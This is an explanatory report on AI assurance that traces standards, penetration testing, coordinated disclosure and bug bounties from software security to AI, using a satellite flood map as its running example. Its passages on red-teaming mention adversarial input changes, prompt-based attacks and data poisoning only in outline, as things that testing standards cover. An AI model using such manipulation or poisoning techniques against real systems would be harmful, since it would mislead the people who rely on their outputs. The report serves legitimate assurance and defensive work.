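# Standards, red-teaming and bug bounties for AI assurance, and their adoption in geospatial work and earth observation

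## What is AI assurance, and what do standards, red-teaming and bug bounties add to it?

AI assurance means gathering and communicating evidence that an AI system works as claimed, at an acceptable risk. People who did not build the system need that evidence before they buy it, license it or act on its output. Standards, red-teaming and bug bounties supply much of this evidence. A standard is a published, agreed document that sets requirements, methods or vocabulary. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail, as an adversary or a careless user might. A bug bounty is an open offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. All three matured in software security before AI developers adopted them.

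Earth observation, the measurement of the Earth's surface and atmosphere mainly from satellites and aircraft, also uses AI, and its products are used by people far removed from those who make them. For example, an emergency planner who uses a satellite flood map to decide which roads to close usually doesn't know how the map was made.

### A claim, evidence and someone who relies on it

Assurance began as an accountants' term, and accountants still define it most exactly. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the profession's international standard, covers assurance work other than financial audits. It defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner collects enough suitable evidence to state a conclusion that should raise the confidence of intended users other than the party responsible for the thing being examined. The practitioner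 judges that thing against stated criteria. *The five elements*, guidance from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains that the conclusion has no frame of reference without them.

For a flood map, the responsible party is the consortium that produces it and the intended user is the planner. The practitioner might be a university group that compares the map with aerial photographs. If the consortium instead hires that group to advise on improving its algorithms, the work counts as consulting rather than assurance.

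The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) similarly describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating. Assurance requires all three steps. For the flood map, someone must measure how much of the real flooding it catches, evaluate whether that is good enough for planning an evacuation, and tell the planner the result.

A claim such as "the map is accurate" is too vague to assure. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a review of about 50 assurance documents for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, identifies 66 needs under 11 headings, including accuracy and privacy, and "trustworthy" can mean any of these. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is about robots, but its advice carries over easily. It recommends that a top-level claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks,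 the operating conditions and the level of acceptable risk. A flood-map claim in that form, with invented figures, might be that version 3 of the flood layer finds at least 85 per cent of the flooded area on open farmland in Europe within six hours of the satellite pass. A planner could then see that the claim does not cover a forested valley.

Someone has to argue that the evidence supports a claim, and engineers in aerospace, railways and healthcare write this argument down as an assurance case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of claims in which the lowest rest on concrete evidence, such as test results, and each level supports the one above. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) stresses that, besides test results, the case records the assumptions that limit the claim and whatever lies outside its scope.

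ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels of assurance, which give the user different degrees of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the map meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step scale for companies that build the most capable AI. On the lower steps, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. On the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but the paper describes the top two steps as not yet feasible.

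Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), also written for MITRE, recommends that operators keep an assurance plan for the whole life of a system. Among other things, the plan specifies which changes to the system or its surroundings require a new assessment. For a flood map, these would likely include a new satellite or a revised elevation model.

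### Testing, audit and certification

People often use "testing", "audit" and "certification" as if they were interchangeable with assurance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking things against requirements, distinguishes them. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. For a flood map, it might measure the share of known flooded points that the map marks as flooded, but this would not settle whether the map is fit for use. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils requirements set beforehand. The object can be a product, a process or a management system. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that the object has fulfilled the requirements.

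Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The maker can do it (first party), a customer or other user can do it (second party), or a body with no stake on either side can do it (third party). A maker's own statement is only a declaration. ISO/IEC still class an outsider's work as first-party if the outsider acts on the maker's behalf and under its control. A red team on a tightly drawn contract with the developer would therefore seem to count as first-party.

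Accreditation is one level higher in ISO/IEC's scheme and applies to the organisations that do the checking. In Britain, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the national accreditation service, UKAS, confirms that organisations which certify, test or inspect do so competently, impartially and consistently. In US geospatial intelligence, the word is used for a pilot scheme in which an authority formally recognises how a particular model was developed and tested. Buyers therefore have to check whether "accredited" describes the model or the laboratory. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

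The boundary between audit and assurance is less settled. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that audits are punitive and focus mainly on outcomes, mostly after deployment, whereas assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. They treat an audit as one large component of assurance. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the wider activity. Brundage and colleagues do so, including a company's governance and internal decisions in an audit as well as its models. ISO/IEC's narrower definition, evaluation against requirements fixed in advance, causes the least confusion.

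### From radar pulse to emergency planner

The European Union's earth observation programme, Copernicus, runs an emergency service that includes Global Flood Monitoring, a product that maps floods worldwide.

The chain starts with the Sentinel-1 satellites. Their radar sends microwave pulses sideways towards the ground and records the strength of the echo, or backscatter. Calm water appears dark because it reflects most of the pulse away, while rough ground returns part of it. Radar works through cloud and in darkness, which is important during a flood. EODC, the earth observation data centre in Vienna that hosts the product's documentation, describes the monitoring as all-weather, day and night.

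Raw echoes depend on the instrument and the viewing angle as well as on the ground, so the next step is calibration. According to EODC, the processing software takes in the satellite's position, removes noise at the image borders and from the instrument's own heat, and converts the signal into standard units of backscatter. It then corrects for terrain using a model of surface heights and fits the result to a fixed grid. The most precise record of the satellite's orbit arrives 20 days after the image, so the service uses a less exact record that is available sooner.

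Three algorithms, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the Vienna University of Technology and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, then detect water independently. The Vienna algorithm models how backscatter at each place varies with the seasons, estimates what the place would look like on that date without a flood, and compares the new image with that estimate. Each algorithm also estimates the uncertainty of its classification (Krullikowski, Chow and colleagues, 2023). According to a workshop presentation on the website of ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, the service determines the flood extent by majority vote and averages the three uncertainties.

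A two-out-of-three vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three algorithms use the same radar image after the same calibration, and an error upstream can make them all wrong together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions against pooling evidence in cases like this without checking whether it shares a common cause of failure.

The resulting map has ten layers. The central one, described in EODC's *GFM Product Output Layers*, shows the observed flood extent. Others give the uncertainty, the land cover and the number of people in the flooded area. An exclusion mask marks places where the radar cannot reliably detect flooding, including dense vegetation and many built-up areas. A planner who ignores the mask may assume these places are not flooded when their status is unknown.

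The last link is the user. According to DLR's *Global Sentinel-1 flood service for Copernicus launched*, the system analyses over a thousand images a day and publishes the results a few hours after the satellite pass. Emergency staff can use the map directly. They can also use it to decide where to request more detailed mapping, according to a report by JRC, the European Commission's research centre.

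Whether this product counts as AI depends on the definition. EODC calls the three methods flood-mapping algorithms. The OECD's definition, which Ward and colleagues adopt, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, and a broad reading would include them. Either way, a trained neural network can do the same job at the same point in the chain, and the planner downstream might never notice the change.

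Geospatial AI is AI that takes in or produces data tied to places, such as imagery and maps. A geospatial foundation model is a large model that developers train on a lot of this data and then adapt to many tasks. One team might use a modest number of labelled images to adapt the model to floods, while others adapt it to crops or burnt forest. A weakness in the shared model could then appear in all three products.

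To judge any of these maps, an evaluator needs reference data, such as field measurements or expert labels. Many people call this ground truth, but the term overstates its reliability, since experts can mislabel images and floodwater may be gone before anyone measures it. Evaluators must also account for spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other. If an evaluator checks 300 independent, randomly chosen points and finds no error, the true error rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce no errors only about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power 300 is 0.049). Three hundred neighbouring pixels from one lake don't support that conclusion, because they are closer to a single observation. A model that scores well may also perform worse in use because of distribution shift, a difference between the data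 it was trained on and the data it is applied to, such as a new region, season or sensor.

### What each practice contributes

The UK government's introductory guide lists a sample of six assurance techniques, from risk assessment to formal verification, but doesn't include red-teaming or bug bounties. It relies heavily on standards, stating that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". That is fair as far as criteria go, but a written requirement can only cover what its drafters thought of. Red-teaming and bug bounties are adversarial practices meant to find the problems they missed.

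| | Standard, with conformity assessment | Red-teaming | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does the work** | Expert committees write the standard; the maker, a customer or an independent body checks against it | A chosen team, in-house or external, often with automated tools | Any outsider who accepts the rules |
| **When** | Often before release, then at intervals | Within a set period, often before a release or major change | For as long as the programme stays open |
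| **Yardstick** | The written requirements | The failures or harms the team sets out to cause | The programme's published scope and its rules for a valid report |
| **What it produces** | A declaration, certificate or list of shortfalls | An account of failures and how to trigger them | A stream of individual reports to verify and fix |
| **What it cannot show** | That the system is safe from dangers the requirements omit | That no other failures exist, or how often failures occur in ordinary use | That anyone searched thoroughly, or that silence means soundness |

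Most kinds of standard could apply to a flood map. One might define terms, so that "flooded" excludes a permanent lake. Another could prescribe how to sample reference data and calculate accuracy, and a third could cover how the operator manages changes to the software. Only a performance standard would set a minimum score. A producer can therefore meet a standard for file formats or management without showing how well the map identifies water. Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In the European Union, a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is called a harmonised standard, and anyone who follows it is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding law.

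A red team would start with a harmful failure and look for conditions that produce it. It might spend two weeks looking for landscapes that the algorithms misclassify as water, or for a small change to the input that removes a real flood from the map. One reproducible case would disprove a claim that such failures cannot happen. A clean result is harder to interpret. Like limited assurance in accounting, it means only that nothing came to the testers' attention, so its value depends on who tested, for how long and with what access.

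A bug bounty lets anyone test a system, without the fixed deadline of a red-team exercise. A hydrologist who knows one river well may spot an error there that no hired team would think to look for. The minimum arrangement is a vulnerability disclosure programme, which is a published channel and set of rules for reporting vulnerabilities. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for reports. Either one works better with a safe harbour, the organisation's promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith testers who follow the rules. Somebody also has to triage incoming reports, sorting them by whether they are valid, new and serious.

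What outsiders may report depends on whether a programme accepts all flaws or only vulnerabilities, a distinction that software security could mostly ignore. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone breach a system's security, for example by replacing the flood map's files on a server. A flaw is any reproducible defect in an AI system's behaviour, including bias, errors and vulnerabilities. If the map always misses flooding in the same kind of settlement, that is a flaw even though nobody has breached its security, and a programme that accepts only vulnerabilities would reject the report.

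## How did these practices take hold in software security?

Software security could mostly ignore the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw because its first demanding customer, the US military, worried above all about people reading files they had no clearance to read. Into the 1960s, defence agencies ran their computers in locked vaults, one batch of jobs at a time. Time-sharing then let many people use one machine at once, often from distant terminals. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission. The command wanted to process classified and unclassified data on one mainframe and still let uncleared users log in. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 1970 that no one could build such a system with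 the technology of the day.

### Grading products

The Pentagon first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria, let manufacturers build to them, and grade the results. The Department of Defense (1983) issued the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. It had seven classes, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (verified design). In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. From B1 upwards, the operating system enforces labels such as "secret", so a program that handles secret data can't copy it into a file open to uncleared users, even if the owner would allow it.

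Government teams at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, examined each product against written criteria. The evaluation of IBM's access-control software, RACF, shows the process working as intended. IBM expected RACF to reach C2, and an early draft of the criteria had listed it as a candidate, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it C1. According to Lipner, the problem seems to have been that RACF lacked a control on "object reuse", so a new file might contain remnants of a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the system too much. A competitor included it and received a C2 rating.

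The drafters assumed that manufacturers would start at C2 and move up to stricter classes, but few did. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products, and only 15 were at B2 or above. Customers had little use for the stricter classes. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried military email on a system with strict labels, the system proved almost unusable. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Computer Security and the U.S. Military*, add the technical obstacle that designers could not in practice eliminate covert channels, the indirect routes by which one program can leak information to another. The criteria also suited an earlier kind of computing. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that the classes applied explicitly to standalone computers. Evaluations peaked in 1994, when organisations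 were busy networking their computers.

European governments had meanwhile written their own criteria, so a manufacturer selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to have its product evaluated twice. The Common Criteria, an international scheme that Lipner dates to 1999, replaced both sets. The manufacturer states what security its product provides, and a licensed laboratory checks that statement to an agreed depth. By 2015, 17 countries ran evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

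### Certifying an organisation

ISO/IEC 27001, first published in 2005 and based on a British standard, applies to an organisation rather than a product. To be certified, the organisation defines which of its activities are in scope, assesses the risks to its information, chooses controls to reduce them and records its reasons. It also audits itself, and its managers review the results. An outside certification body checks that the organisation has done all this, normally returns every year, and repeats the full audit every three years.

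A Common Criteria certificate covers a named version of a product in a stated configuration, so it may not cover the product after an update. An ISO 27001 certificate remains valid after updates because it covers how the organisation manages risk, but the auditor need not have attacked, or even run, any software the organisation sells. If the operator of a flood map held one, its customers could expect orderly backups and some control over who can alter the files. They would still need to check the certificate's scope, which may cover only a single data centre.

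### The paperwork objection

By the mid-1980s manufacturers were complaining that evaluation had become a matter of producing documents. At C2 and B1, the Orange Book required only a user's guide, an administrator's manual, test records and a short account of the design. But evaluators began to insist on detailed design documents, saying they couldn't understand the product without them. Manufacturers hired people to write these documents, which, by Lipner's account, satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide the engineers. The two sides argued over interpretations in an online forum of more than 2,500 entries, including one from 1988 that defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

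In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to demonstrate security flaws in commercial products. Products that had passed evaluation resisted attack no better than those that hadn't.

Most major manufacturers did take their operating systems through C2 evaluation, and the features it required, such as control over who may open a file, are now ordinary. Evaluation may therefore have raised the minimum level of security, even if it never identified the strongest products. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's secure development process, grants that the case for C2 is better than the case for the higher classes, but considers it an open question whether manufacturers would have added the features anyway. He concludes that the scheme's costs appear to outweigh its benefits.

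The governments behind the Common Criteria eventually accepted much of the objection. They dropped the detailed examinations that required all the design documents, and now specify narrow security features and the tests that verify them. These tests are easier to repeat but show less about a product's overall security. In 2014 the US scheme stopped doing broad evaluations of operating systems because the benefit didn't justify the cost.

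### Tiger teams and penetration tests

Attacking a system to test it is an older idea than grading it. In Cold War exercises, American planners assigned the colour red to the opposing side, whose players became known as the red team. In the 1970s the US government applied the same idea to computers, using small groups known as tiger teams to break into its own machines. The Air Force tried this on Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had made security a basic goal. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell, both Air Force officers, reported that they had got past its protections and showed how an intruder could leave a hidden entrance for later use.

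Schell later became deputy director of the centre that issued the Orange Book, and his earlier experience partly shaped its criteria. A tiger team could prove that a system was insecure but never that it was secure, however often the owner patched it. To escape this cycle of attacks and patches, Schell and his colleagues proposed passing every request for data through a small security core, simple enough to analyse completely. The record of evaluated products in the late 1990s suggests that products still needed testing by attackers after they had been analysed on paper.

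Penetration testing turned the tiger team into a commercial service. A client hires a firm to attack agreed systems, within agreed dates and rules, and report what it finds. A red-team exercise usually has a broader aim, such as reaching a particular database by any permitted route, and also tests whether the defenders notice. In 1997 a team from the National Security Agency played a hostile state in an unannounced exercise, Eligible Receiver, and broke into Defense Department networks.

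Both depend on a few people who have limited time and tend to work in similar ways. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, draw on an older theory that each tester, by bringing particular skills and habits, in effect runs the software in conditions no one else has tried. On this view, a hundred people who look briefly will find flaws that five people would miss however long they looked.

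### The dispute over disclosure

Outsiders were finding security flaws in software long before manufacturers invited them to look. Someone who found a flaw could report it privately to the manufacturer, publish it, or sell it. Supporters of full disclosure, who came largely from the hacker and open-source communities, published all the details immediately. They argued that manufacturers ignored private reports and fixed flaws only under public pressure, and that customers had a right to know so they could at least switch off the affected feature. Manufacturers replied that publication told every attacker about the flaw before customers had a patch to install.

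Both arguments are sound, and which weighs more depends on how the manufacturer responds to a private report. The compromise, first called responsible disclosure and now usually called coordinated disclosure, makes the outcome depend on that response. Suppose a student discovers that a company's web form reveals other customers' addresses. She reports it to the company with the steps to reproduce it. The company acknowledges the report, confirms the problem, and agrees on a publication date with her. After it releases a fix, both publish, the company to tell customers what to install and the student to explain what she found. If the company does nothing, she still publishes on that date.

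This arrangement gave manufacturers time and let the full-disclosure camp keep its threat to publish. The two sides still disagree about how long the wait should be. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre for such reports, has long allowed 45 days, while Google's in-house research team, Project Zero, made 90 days its norm.

Two international standards codify the procedure. ISO/IEC 29147 (2014, revised 2018) covers how the company receives reports, keeps the reporter informed and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 (2013, revised 2019) covers the company's internal work, from verifying the problem to developing and releasing the remedy. ISO/IEC 29147 also describes what a useful report contains. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) recommends that bounty programmes request more of those details, since they make a reported problem easier to reproduce.

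Lawmakers have since made parts of this compulsory. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that US civilian agencies must have a vulnerability disclosure policy and that software manufacturers have obligations under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The paper also describes the shared records that make coordination practical. The CVE list, begun in 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, so organizations in different countries can be sure they are discussing the same one. A companion list classifies the underlying weaknesses, and a scoring system rates severity numerically.

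### Paying for bugs

In October 1995 the browser company Netscape offered rewards to people who found faults in a test version of Navigator 2.0. According to the Associated Press report, which The Spokesman-Review printed as *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, Netscape offered $1,000 for a "severe" security flaw and a choice of company merchandise for lesser bugs. Netscape alone decided what counted as severe, and companies that run bounties have generally made that decision themselves ever since.

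Bug bounties spread slowly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started paying for bug reports in 2004, according to iTnews' *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive*, and Google did the same for its Chrome browser in 2010. Specialist platforms then made bounties available to organisations without Google's staff by recruiting testers, hosting the rules, passing on the payments and often sorting the reports. HackerOne, one of the largest platforms, received its first report in late 2013. By its own count in *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, over 250 organisations were using it by July 2015 and had resolved 10,000 valid vulnerabilities.

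The US government held its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, on five public websites from 18 April to 12 May 2016. The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) records that the first report arrived after 13 minutes. The 1,410 registered participants sent 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid vulnerabilities that no one had already reported. The pilot cost $150,000, and about half of that went to the testers. The US Digital Service, the government technology unit that helped run the pilot, adds in *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* that the department's earlier penetration tests had missed all 138 vulnerabilities.

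The Digital Service puts the cost at under $1,100 per vulnerability and compares the total with the $1 million the department thought an outside firm would have charged. The $1 million is an estimate for an audit that never took place, so the saving is uncertain. The 138 missed vulnerabilities are firmer evidence, though only that a crowd finds things a contracted team doesn't. Nobody tested whether the contracted team would have found others that the crowd missed.

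### The economics of software bounties

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties, an average of about $1,160 each, and Mozilla had paid about $570,000 for 190, an average of about $3,000 each. Reports from the programmes accounted for 28 per cent of the vulnerabilities that Chrome patched and announced in that period, and 24 per cent of Firefox's. Network Computing reported that daily spending on rewards averaged $485 for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while the paper estimated the cost of a single security developer at $500 a day. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of the programmes because it counts only rewards, and employees still had to read the reports and repair the code.

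Maillart and colleagues collected dated records of rewards from 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of opening, after which the rate of valid reports fell roughly as 1/*t*<sup>0.4</sup>, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme receives about a fifth as many valid reports in its 52nd week as in its first. The pattern varied between programmes, with Twitter's rate staying nearly constant.

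Their explanation is based on the tester's expected payoff, which is the probability of finding another bug multiplied by the reward for it. Rewards for later bugs were higher on average, but not by enough to make up for the falling probability of finding them. Testers therefore did better by moving to a new programme, and one opened about every two months. A programme may stop receiving reports because testers have left, even though bugs remain.

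Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied the effect of higher rewards in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for bugs in the most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. The study covers 957 bugs from 487 people over two years and compares the trend with two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

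Google's higher rewards seem to have improved the quality of bug reports more than their number. Reports of exceptional quality rose by 211 per cent, from 1.5 to 4.67 a month, while the average payment rose by 157 per cent. Each 1 per cent of extra reward therefore went with about 1.3 per cent more of these reports, though this elasticity is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.36 to 5.39. The monthly average for all bugs rose by 37 per cent, but tests for a break when rewards increased found no clear evidence that the money had caused it. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few very productive ones arrived, and established testers shifted their effort to the more valuable targets.

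Many bug-bounty reports are of no use to the organisations that receive them. According to Wang and colleagues, most reports to Google's programmes never lead to a bug that a product team has to deal with. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, attribute the large number of invalid reports partly to a mismatch between what testers and organisations stand to gain. At Hack the Pentagon, only 12 per cent of reports were both valid and new. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist interviewed by Duo for *taking hype out of bug bounty programs*, blames duplicates for much of this. Hack the Army, the better-planned successor to Hack the Pentagon, had 371 eligible participants and accepted 118 of 416 reports, or 28 per cent.

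*Bug Bounty Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) describes invitation-only programmes on Bugcrowd as yielding fewer contributions of potentially higher quality. The choice between open and invitation-only programmes has become more pressing now that AI tools can write plausible reports by the hundred.

### What the practices relied on

Software bounties and red teams worked under four conditions that practitioners rarely had to state: people agreed on what counted as a bug, someone could fix it, testers had legal protection, and there were enough skilled testers.

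Agreement on what counts as a bug rests on a shared definition. The CVE list defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A tester who can read another customer's address has found one, and can prove it by repeating the steps. Reviewers still have to use judgement, but disputes have mostly been over borderline cases. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, compared near-identical reports on HackerOne that had received different decisions and found that reviewers tended to favour people with higher reputations. Some rejected reports described real problems that were outside the programme's scope or seemed too minor to act on.

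A report is of little use unless it reaches someone who can change the code. The Pentagon kept a team on standby to repair its websites as reports came in, and held daily calls with everyone concerned. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, found that other website owners took a long time to patch their sites, even though the platform studied evaluated new reports exceptionally fast. Disclosure deadlines also depend on a fix being possible, because publishing a flaw that cannot be fixed only exposes users.

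Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, and good intentions may not be a defence. Hack the Pentagon therefore gave participants legal consent to use specified techniques on the five sites, and the organisers worked through payments and background checks with the department's lawyers. They hired HackerOne partly to reassure testers who feared that the government was compiling a database of hackers. The department then began writing a permanent disclosure policy so that anyone could report a vulnerability in its systems without fear of prosecution, whether or not a bounty was open.

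Hack the Pentagon registered 1,410 testers, but only about 250 sent in a report. Finifter and colleagues found that the typical recipient of a Chrome or Firefox reward had received just one. Moussouris, who analysed 61 HackerOne programmes with researchers at MIT, says that most of the money goes to a small, skilled group. The pool of testers is therefore smaller than it looks, and programmes compete for the best of them. The pool exists because web software is everywhere. A technique that works on one site often works on the next, so people can practise cheaply and earn all or part of a living by moving between programmes. A new field, whether it deals in chatbots or satellite maps, can't assume any of these four conditions.

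### The 2020 proposal to carry the practices over to AI

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for outsiders to check AI developers' claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. Many companies had by then published ethical principles that no one could enforce. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, and its authors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. It made ten recommendations, including that developers run red-team exercises and share their methods, and that they pilot "bias and safety bounties".

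For red-teaming, they saw the main difficulty as a shortage of people. A growing number of industry laboratories had red teams, but few developers had staff who understood both how attackers plan and how to fool a machine-learning model. They suggested a professional community working across companies, which would spread the cost and give smaller developers access to good testers, though competitors would have to settle how to protect trade secrets. They also warned that if everyone adopted the same methods, they might all miss the same problems and feel safer than they were.

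The bounty proposal was the bolder one because it extended payment from security vulnerabilities to other flaws. It cites research by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered racial bias in a widely used algorithm that affected millions of patients. An ordinary bug bounty would have had no category for this finding. People with such complaints usually took them to journalists or social media. A bounty would give them a formal way to report problems to the developer and a financial incentive to do so.

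The authors acknowledged that the analogy with security bugs was imperfect, and the unsolved problems they listed largely correspond to advantages that software had and AI lacked. Developers would need to set prices for biases of different severity and decide how to evaluate submissions. AI had no equivalent of the security community's norms on when to publish flaws. The pool of bounty hunters might be too small to give much assurance. Developers also could not count on being able to fix what was reported, since nobody expected AI systems to be fully robust. The authors suggested that a developer might pay for some reports even without a ready fix, because users would benefit from knowing accurately where the system fails.

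## What do AI standards require, and can conformity be checked?

Users can learn where an AI system fails only if people agree on how to look for failures and report them. Standards committees have been writing many such agreements. By July 2026, the joint AI committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's national quality portal, Portail Qualité. The committee's European counterpart had published 18 and was working on 35.

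A buyer is most likely to come across four kinds of document. Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its AI work, and testing standards cover how to examine a system. Security baselines list the minimum protections against attack. Voluntary risk frameworks describe good practice but don't offer a certificate.

### Management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. An organisation follows much the same steps to get certified, from defining the scope to a review by its managers. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. It compares its safeguards with an annex of 38 controls written for AI and justifies leaving any out.

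The outside auditor reads the resulting documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures, but has no duty to run the model. At the operator of a flood map, the sample might include the validation report for the latest version and the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. One control requires the organisation to define how it will validate its systems and by what criteria. The organisation chooses the criteria itself, so an operator that aimed to detect 60 per cent of flooding, and did so, could in principle earn the same certificate as one that aimed for 90 per cent.

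ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. National accreditation services can check certifiers against it. SmartCitiesWorld reports that Singapore already has an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor who knows the subject is more likely to notice, for example, that a validation report relied on images from the training data, though the audit still assesses the organisation.

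### Testing methods

The ISO/IEC 42119 series comes closest to examining what a model does. Part 2, which ISO (2025) describes as an overview of testing AI systems, adapts an older series on software testing. Testers first list what could go wrong with the system, then choose tests that address those risks, run them and document the results. Part 2 covers ordinary software tests, tests of the model and tests of the data, such as checking whether the labels are sound. It also covers concept drift, a distribution shift that develops over time and reduces performance. For example, a flood map could become less accurate if farmers in a region switched to a crop that reflects radar differently.

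Part 2 also defines ground truth as the value recorded on a labelled item, with a note that this value need not match the real world.

An organisation that follows part 2 produces test plans, test cases, logs and reports of any problems. An auditor with these documents and access to the system could repeat the tests, which management system records rarely allow. But part 2 is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, and it explains how to choose and run tests without defining what score is good enough.

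The parts on adversarial testing are much less advanced. ISO numbers the stages of a document from 10 (proposal) to 60 (publication). Part 3, on verification and validation by methods such as simulation and formal proof, entered stage 50 (approval) in February 2026, according to ISO. Part 7, on red-teaming, entered stage 20 as a new project on 15 April 2025, and Germany's standards body still listed it at that stage, as an approved work item, in the summer of 2026 (DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). Part 8, on generative AI that takes text and returns text, was also at stage 20, although ISO noted that a working group had prepared a draft. Neither Part 7 nor Part 8 had reached the stage at which the full committee comments on a draft.

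Part 7 is to cover how to plan, carry out and report a red-team exercise on any type of AI system, so it could apply to a system that maps floods as well as to a chatbot. Part 8, which Singapore proposed, is narrower. Delegates discussed it at the committee's plenary meeting in Singapore in April 2026. The ISO proposal combines red-teaming with benchmarking, in which testers score a system against a target fixed in advance. It limits red-teaming to attacks made through prompts, which leaves out data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

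According to the proposal, current methods are fragmented, and its own approach will produce results that people can reproduce and compare. Yet it deliberately sets no figures, such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could presumably try 50 prompts and another 50,000, and both could claim to have followed part 8. Their results would be comparable only if each also published what it had done.

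### Security baselines

In late 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It applies to organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI, and follows a voluntary British code of practice from January 2025. To conform, an organisation must meet the provisions that use "shall"; those that use "should" are recommendations.

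*Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) highlights two duties, both familiar from software security. Organisations must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, and they must test security before release, including how the system behaves when someone manipulates it or tries to extract sensitive information. Operators are expected to test again before deployment and to treat a major update as a new release. Woolslayer is policy counsel at HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes and red-teaming, and this may explain the emphasis.

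An auditor can confirm the disclosure policy by visiting a website. To check the testing duty, the auditor would see test reports and records of how the organisation responded to the findings. Somebody has then examined the model's behaviour, though usually not the auditor, and the thoroughness of the attack depends largely on whoever commissioned it. ETSI encourages organisations to use independent testers.

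ETSI's requirements also allow for the fact that developers can't always fix what outsiders report, a difficulty raised in the 2020 proposal for AI bounties. Developers must supply patches where possible and have contingency plans for models they can't easily update. For a flood map, the plan might be to withdraw the automated layer and tell users to request manual mapping. The requirements cover only security, however, so an operator could meet the baseline without learning of flaws that are not security vulnerabilities.

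### Voluntary risk frameworks

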